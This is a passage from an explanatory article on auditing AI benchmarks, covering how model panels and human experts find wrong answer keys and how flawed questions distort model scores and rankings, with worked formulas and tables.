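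*Unanimously Wrong* also tested whether evidence could separate right answers from wrong ones. The models answered again after seeing retrieved text that argued against their unanimous answer. Across three benchmarks, they abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of their wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of their right ones. Telling them to play devil's advocate, without new evidence, changed none of the 746 answers tested. An auditor could use this test to decide which flagged questions to read first, but it can't replace human judgment because the models still kept most of their wrong answers.

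### Models as auditors

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) compared model checkers with human judges. One of its two test sets, BLiMP, consists of pairs of English sentences, one labelled acceptable and the other unacceptable. A panel of three models, each choosing the better sentence, flagged 1.7% of the pairs, although 5.5% lacked support from the human judges. The models nearly always chose the sentence labelled acceptable. They had evidently learned the pattern behind the pairs, so they do well on the test but often miss pairs whose labels people would dispute.

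Models that rated the sentences instead had the opposite problem, flagging 5.4% to 23.2% of the pairs that at least three-quarters of the judges supported. A builder who deleted every flagged pair would lose these good pairs. The best model checker predicted other judges' verdicts about as well as one person did, but not as well as a panel of three. The task is hard for people too, since even a panel of five had an F1 of only 37 on BLiMP.

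Nananukul and Kejriwal had a model audit medical questions. Twelve models from six providers answered 3,076 questions from four benchmarks, and all twelve missed 107 of them. On 94 of those, at least eight models chose the same answer. The researchers then had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine the keys of two groups of questions:

| Questions | Number | Key judged wrong, outdated or ambiguous |
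|---|---|---|
| missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 (61%) |
| the four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 (13%) |

No clinician has confirmed any of these 125 verdicts, though some of the disputed questions look doubtful. One asks whether the Barthel index, a score of how well patients manage daily tasks, is by itself an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The keyed answer is "yes", and all twelve models answered "no". However, the question comes from PubMedQA, where the only options are "yes", "no" and "maybe" and the correct answer depends on what a particular study concluded. PubMedQA supplies 42 of the 107 questions, and with only two wrong options, models can easily agree on the same wrong answer.

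In the study's one small human check, a veterinarian reviewed 50 grades that another model had given to free-text answers. The veterinarian agreed with 49 of the grades and flagged two of the 50 answer keys as possibly wrong. This agreement is good evidence that the model can compare an answer with a key, but not that a model can tell whether the key is right.

*Jais 3* used models to decide which questions to remove from 15 sets of Arabic benchmark questions. The candidates were all the questions that at least one of several strong models had missed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol separately judged each candidate with the answer key in view. They had to name the problem, suggest a repair and judge whether the question was still solvable. *Jais 3* removed a question only if all three found a serious problem, even if they disagreed about what it was.

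The audit removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions, or 5.3%. The rate varied from 0.6% in a test of cultural knowledge to 18.2% in MedAraBench, a medical benchmark. One removed question, translated from English, asks how many letters a child writes when copying the alphabet several times. The answer key has 130, which is five times the 26 letters of the English alphabet. A reader of the Arabic question would reasonably use the Arabic alphabet's 28 letters and answer 140.

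Arabic speakers reviewed a random sample of the removed questions. Such a review can measure precision, but not how many flawed questions the judges kept. The Arabic version of GSM8K suggests that they kept many. The audit removed 13 of its 1,319 questions, whereas the people who made the platinum revision of the English original removed 110. Translation may have fixed a few of those 110, and the human reviewers were stricter about ambiguity, but the gap is large.

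### Questions that every model answers correctly

All these audits start from a conflict between the models and the key, or among the models, so they miss flawed questions where there is no conflict. *Jais 3* acknowledges that its method can't detect a flaw in a question that all the selected models answered correctly. Searching for unusual patterns across models, as in *Fantastic Bugs*, doesn't find these flaws either, because a question that every model gets right has no pattern to analyse.

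The experts who voted on whether to revise or remove questions in BioEVAL, the bioengineering benchmark, checked questions that all the models had answered correctly according to the key, as well as those that most had missed. Only a check of the first group can reveal a wrong key that every model reproduces, whether because the models memorized it or because they make the same mistake as the question's writer. It can also reveal questions with a second correct option that no model chose, and questions that lack necessary information but whose intended answer is easy to guess.

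In the audits of GSM8K and MedQA, models matched the key on most of the faulty questions. Auditing only the answers that were marked wrong restores points that models lost unfairly but leaves the points that they gained from flawed questions.

People also have to read both groups equally closely, or the comparison means little. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), an audit of questions about Mexican regulations, reports that its checks were uneven. A dedicated AI adjudicator checked each of the 16 questions that both available models had failed, while the other 119 got a lighter check. If an audit of this kind finds more flaws among the failed questions, some of the difference may come from the closer reading. Mixing the two groups and hiding the models' results from the judges would prevent this.

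People can also estimate recall by checking a sample of unflagged questions, though not very precisely. Suppose an auditor flags 100 of 1,000 questions, and people find that 60 of those are flawed. They also check 100 of the other 900 and find three flawed questions. The best estimate is that 27 of the 900 are flawed, which gives a recall of 60/87, or 69%. But three in 100 is compatible with a true rate from 1.0% to 8.5%, so 9 to 76 of the unflagged questions could be flawed, and recall could be from 44% to 87%. A useful estimate needs a sample of several hundred questions.

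### Dividing the work

Models can do the first pass cheaply. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid $60.60 for all twelve models to answer all 3,076 medical questions, less than a specialist was paid per hour to work on GPQA. The models should answer without seeing the answer key, and a program can then compare their answers with it.

The best questions to check first are those where many strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. On MMLU, 63 of 69 such questions turned out to have wrong keys. If the estimate of 157 wrong keys in total is about right, the remaining 5,337 questions contain about 94 more, or one in 57. Questions flagged by weaker signals, such as low scores or disagreement between models, come next, but most of them are probably sound.

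How useful flags are also depends on the test. As the best models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors falls on flawed items. Guo found that, for the five most accurate models on ImageNet-Hard, 42% to 48% of errors were on images that people or model judges considered mislabelled. Agreement among models is weaker evidence that an item is flawed when the test is very hard for the models or has only two or three options per question. Auditors of such tests should spend more of their time on a random sample and less on flagged items.

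People should make the final decision, and they should answer each question before they see the key or the models' answer. The physicians who checked MedQA answered before they saw the key. The IslamicTurathBench team asked experts to review the flagged questions. If it had deleted them all instead, it would have lost 350 sound questions along with 112 flawed ones, all of which the experts were able to repair.

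## What flawed questions do to scores and rankings

On a benchmark with flawed items, part of a model's score comes from matching keys that it shouldn't have to match. Let r be the share of flawed items, a the model's accuracy on the valid items, and g the rate at which it matches the key on the flawed ones. Its score is then

S = (1 − r)a + rg

Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are flawed, and a model answers 90% of the valid questions correctly and matches 30% of the flawed keys. It gets 810 + 30 = 840 points, or 84%. Removing the flawed items raises the score to 90%, and in general removal changes it by

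a − S = r(a − g)

The score rises if the model does better on valid items than on flawed ones, and falls if it does worse.

A model that answers every valid item correctly scores 1 − r + rg, where r is the share of items that are flawed and g is the share of those flawed items on which the model's answer matches the key. Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of MMLU items are flawed. At that rate, the model would score 93.5% if it never matched a flawed key and 95.1% if it matched a quarter of them. To score 97%, a model must match at least 54% of the flawed keys, even if it answers every valid item correctly. Ansari and colleagues warn that training models for higher scores on flawed benchmarks could reinforce wrong answers and penalise correct reasoning.

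A model's accuracy on the valid items can't be determined from its score alone. At the same flaw rate, a model that scores 93.3% could have an accuracy on those items anywhere from 92.8%, if it matches every flawed key, to 99.8%, if it matches none.

### How often models match a flawed key

The value of g depends on the kind of flaw. In the prime-number examples, a solver who knew the primes never matched a wrong key, but matched the key half the time when two options were correct and a quarter of the time when none was. Models can match more flawed keys than this by repeating the writer's mistake, memorising the key or picking the least bad option. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven models matched the original key on 8% to 20% of the questions whose problem or answer the experts later changed.

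The first release of MMLU-Redux has 258 faulty questions. A solver who knows every subject would match none of the 84 wrong keys. By guessing, it would match about 7.5 of the 30 keys on questions with no correct answer and, assuming two correct options each, about 17.5 of the 35 keys on questions with several. The other 109 questions have unclear wording or options. If the solver guesses the intended answer to half of these, it matches the key on 31% of all the faulty questions (g = 31%). If it guesses the intended answer to 90% of them, g is 48%.

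Two benchmarks with similar flaw rates can therefore distort scores by different amounts. Vendrow and colleagues found faults in 9% of their GSM8K sample and 10% of their sample from SVAMP, another set of word problems. By their error counts, cleaning raised the models' average accuracy from 96.6% to 98.1% on GSM8K and from 93.7% to 98.4% on SVAMP. The gain was larger on SVAMP because the models had matched the answer key on only about 52% of its faulty questions, compared with about 82% of GSM8K's.

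### When the weaker model comes first

Flawed items can put the weaker of two models ahead. Suppose 6.49% of a benchmark's items are flawed. Model A is stronger, but model B could still score higher by matching more of the flawed answer keys, perhaps because its training data included the test and the keys.

| | Accuracy on valid items | Flawed keys matched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 25% | 93.3% |
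| Model B | 96% | 60% | 93.7% |

On 10,000 questions, A would score about 187 points more than B on the valid items but about 227 fewer on the flawed ones, so B would finish about 40 points ahead.

In general, B overtakes a more accurate model A when

r(g_B − g_A) > (1 − r)(a_A − a_B)

The next table shows how far B's rate of matching flawed keys must exceed A's to cancel A's lead on the valid items. All differences are in percentage points.

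| Share of items flawed | A leads by 0.5 | A leads by 2 | A leads by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5 | impossible | impossible |
| 5% | 9.5 | 38 | 95 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 18 | 45 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 4.7 | 11.7 |

If 5% of items are flawed, they are unlikely to reverse a five-point lead but could reverse a lead of half a point. Leading models are often that close. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's medical tests, the confidence intervals of the four best models overlapped on every benchmark.

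Two of those four, DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash, tied with 2,671 correct answers out of 3,076. After the researchers removed the 125 questions whose keys a model auditor had rejected, Flash led 89.87% to 89.56%. These percentages imply that Pro had matched 28 of the rejected keys and Flash only 19. If the auditor was right about the keys, Flash was actually ahead by nine questions.

Questions that every model misses can't affect the ranking, because they lower every model's score by the same amount. In that study, all twelve models in the main comparison missed the same 107 questions, which lowered each model's highest attainable score by 3.5 points. The 134 picture questions from MMStar that Degtiarev and colleagues listed for human review also can't affect the ranking, whether their answer keys are right or wrong.

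Flawed items can also make models look more alike than they are. If two models match flawed keys equally often, the gap between their scores is their gap on the valid items multiplied by 1 − r, the share of items that are valid. Before the physics audit of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3%, and Fable 5 and Kimi K3 both scored 47.0%. On the 57% of questions that remained, they scored 78.7%, 75.7% and 72.8%. Given the final gap of 5.8 points between GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi K3, the formula predicts a gap of 3.3 points before the audit, but the actual gap was about 0.3 points. Kimi K3 may have matched more of the flawed keys, or the new set of answers may have favoured GPT-5.6-Sol.

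### Checking only a model's failures

Auditors often check only the questions a model got wrong, so flawed questions stay in the benchmark if the model's answer matched the key. Suppose 60 of 1,000 questions are flawed. A model answers 893 of the 940 valid questions correctly and matches the key on 15 of the flawed ones, so its original score is 90.8%.

| What the auditor removes | Calculation | Score |
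|---|---|---|
| all 60 flawed items | 893/940 | 95.0% |
| only the 45 flawed items the model missed | 908/955 | 95.1% |
| those 45 and nine valid items it also missed | 908/946 | 96.0% |

Leaving in the 15 flawed items where the model matched the answer key adds only a tenth of a point to its score. Wrongly excusing nine real failures adds nine times as much, and when an audit reviews only failures, mistakes of this kind can only raise the score. Flawed items left in the score matter more when a weak model matches the key on many of them. A model with 470 correct answers on the valid items and 45 matches on flawed ones would score 52.3% after such an audit, although its true accuracy is 50%.

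Using the same cleaned set to compare models causes a larger problem. Suppose a second model also answers 893 valid items correctly and matches 15 flawed keys, none of which the first model matched. The two models are equally good and have the same original score. If the auditor removes the 45 flawed items that the first model missed, the first model scores 95.1%. The removed items include all 15 whose flawed keys the second model matched, so it scores 893/955, or 93.5%.

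The physics audit may contain an example. On four of its six benchmarks, the auditors chose which questions to review based only on GPT-5.6-Sol's failures. On UGPhysics, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6-Sol by 86.5% to 83.0% before the audit and trailed it by 90.9% to 92.1% afterwards. If only the set of questions had changed, Gemini would have scored about 12 points on the 18 removed questions and GPT-5.6-Sol about 7.5. But Ansari and colleagues also used a new grader and collected new answers, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the reversal came from the choice of questions.

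It is fairer to review every question that any of the models missed, as Vendrow and colleagues did for the platinum benchmarks. A flawed question then goes unreviewed only if every model's answer matches its key. Such questions add the same number of points to every score, so they make the models look slightly better but don't change their order.

To find the remaining flaws, auditors also have to check questions that every model got right. Nananukul and Kejriwal mixed 60 such questions into their audit without telling the auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, which ones they were, and it rejected none of the answer keys. Finding no faults in 60 questions is still compatible with a fault rate of up to about 6%, or 87 of the 1,448 questions that all twelve models answered correctly. The auditor may also make some of the same mistakes as the tested models.

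### Changes measured in audits

The table compares the effects of the main audits. The changes in scores are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Audit | Flaw rate | Change in scores | Change in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Northcutt and colleagues | 5.8% | +1.4 for NASNet-Large, +2.2 for ResNet-18 | hardly any among 34 models |
| MedQA | Google's physicians | 7.4% | +0.7 for Med-Gemini | only one model rescored |
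| MMLU | Gema and colleagues | 6.5% | about +2 on average | large changes reported, not all due to flaws |
| GSM8K | Vendrow and colleagues | 9% | +1.5 on average | no comparison on the same answers |
| four medical benchmarks | Nananukul and Kejriwal | 4.1%, judged by a model | +2 to +3 | one tie broken among 12 models |
| HLE | Zhai and colleagues | about 26% | +7.8 to +11.5 | one tie broken among seven models |
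| HLE, physics | Ansari and colleagues | 43% | +15 to +31 | one tie broken among six models |
| CMT-Benchmark | Ansari and colleagues | 60% | +16 to +32 | Kimi K3 falls from first to third of six |
| UGPhysics | Ansari and colleagues | 18% | +4 to +10 | GPT-5.6-Sol rises from second to first of three |
| PHYBench | Ansari and colleagues | 13%, plus grader errors | +43 to +64 | GPT-5.6-Sol rises from third to first of three |
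| SWE-bench | OpenAI's developers | 68% excluded | +17 for GPT-4o | only one model rescored |

The flaw rates aren't strictly comparable, because the auditors used different standards. The ImageNet gains are calculated from the corrected labels alone. The MMLU figure is the difference between the average scores that Balepur and colleagues measured for ten models on samples of MMLU (79%) and MMLU-Redux (81%). Part of the SWE-bench gain came from easier tasks.

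A high flaw rate doesn't by itself change how models rank. About a quarter of HLE questions had a faulty problem or answer, but the models' rates of matching the old answer keys on those questions differed by at most 12 percentage points. The flaws could therefore shift one model's score relative to another's by about three points at most, and usually by much less. Gemini 3 Pro led Claude Opus 4.6 by 1.5 points, and Opus gained only about 0.3 points on Gemini by matching slightly more of the faulty keys. Gemini still led after the repairs.

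On ImageNet, wrong labels widened NASNet-Large's lead over the weaker ResNet-18, but correcting them reduced that lead by less than one point. Northcutt and colleagues also simulated more wrong labels, using essentially the same weighted average as the formula above. In that simulation, when ResNet-18 overtakes the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, ResNet-50 still leads on the stored labels, so someone choosing a model by the usual score would not notice the reversal.

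Kimi K3's fall on CMT-Benchmark is less dramatic than it looks, because it had led GPT-5.6-Sol by only one answer out of 200. Each model answered the 50 questions four times, and the scores were 61.5% and 61.0%. Almost any correction could have changed their order. On PHYBench, the new grader explains most of the change.

Removing flawed items can also raise strong models' scores more than weak models', because a − g is usually larger for a model that knows more. On HLE's physics questions, GPT-5.6-Sol gained 31 points and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B gained 15. Repairing items can have the opposite effect if the repaired questions are easy, as they were in HLE-Verified.

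### Removing the same number at random

Removing even sound questions can change how models rank, because a shorter test is less precise. Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions. The first correctly answers 30 questions that the second gets wrong, the second correctly answers 24 that the first gets wrong, and on the other 946 both are right or both are wrong, so the first leads by six. Removing 65 questions at random puts the second model ahead about once in a thousand tries, and removing 500 does so about one time in six.

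Comparing an audit with random removal of questions is most useful when the audit removes much of a test. In the comparison by Balepur and colleagues, for example, the average scores imply that the filter for writing flaws removed about four-fifths of the questions. The filter moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first, with 96.1% to GPT-5's 95.8%. Random removal, averaged over 100 draws, moved it only to second.

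Taking questions at random from the whole collection shouldn't change a model's average score, but GPT-5's rose from 87.8% to 91.6%. The random sets therefore probably kept as many questions from each benchmark as the filtered set did, which gave more weight to benchmarks with fewer writing flaws. If so, the changed mix of benchmarks moved Gemini up to second place, and removing badly written questions moved it to first, with a lead of only 0.3 points.

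### Reporting a cleaned score

A cleaned score is hard to interpret without the original score and the exact set of questions used. For the model in the example above, a full report might read: "90.8% (908 of 1,000) on version 1.0 and 95.0% (893 of 940) on version 1.1, which removes the 60 questions in the attached list. Both scores use the same saved answers and the same grader." The 95% interval for the cleaned score is 93.4% to 96.2%, so another model scoring 95.5% isn't clearly better.

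The version number matters because two teams can clean the same benchmark differently and repairs can add new flaws, as Balepur and colleagues found. The list of removed questions lets others restore those they consider sound. With the labels in HLE-Verified, anyone with saved answers can calculate a score that excludes the uncertain questions. Zhai and colleagues also record whether they changed the problem, the solution or the answer.

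If the keys, the wording or the grader have also changed, it is useful to calculate a third score by applying the original scoring to the original answers, but only on the questions that remain. The difference between this score and the first comes from removing questions, and the rest of the change comes from the other revisions. For example, the questions, the keys and the number of attempts all changed between the physics audit's two scores for CritPt, the set of research-level problems, and Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores may not be strictly comparable.

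Publishing the result for each question also makes mistakes in the totals easier to find. Zhai and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3.2's gain on the full set as 11.5 points in their results table and as 10.8 in the text. With the model's saved answers and both sets of answer keys, a reader could work out which figure is right.
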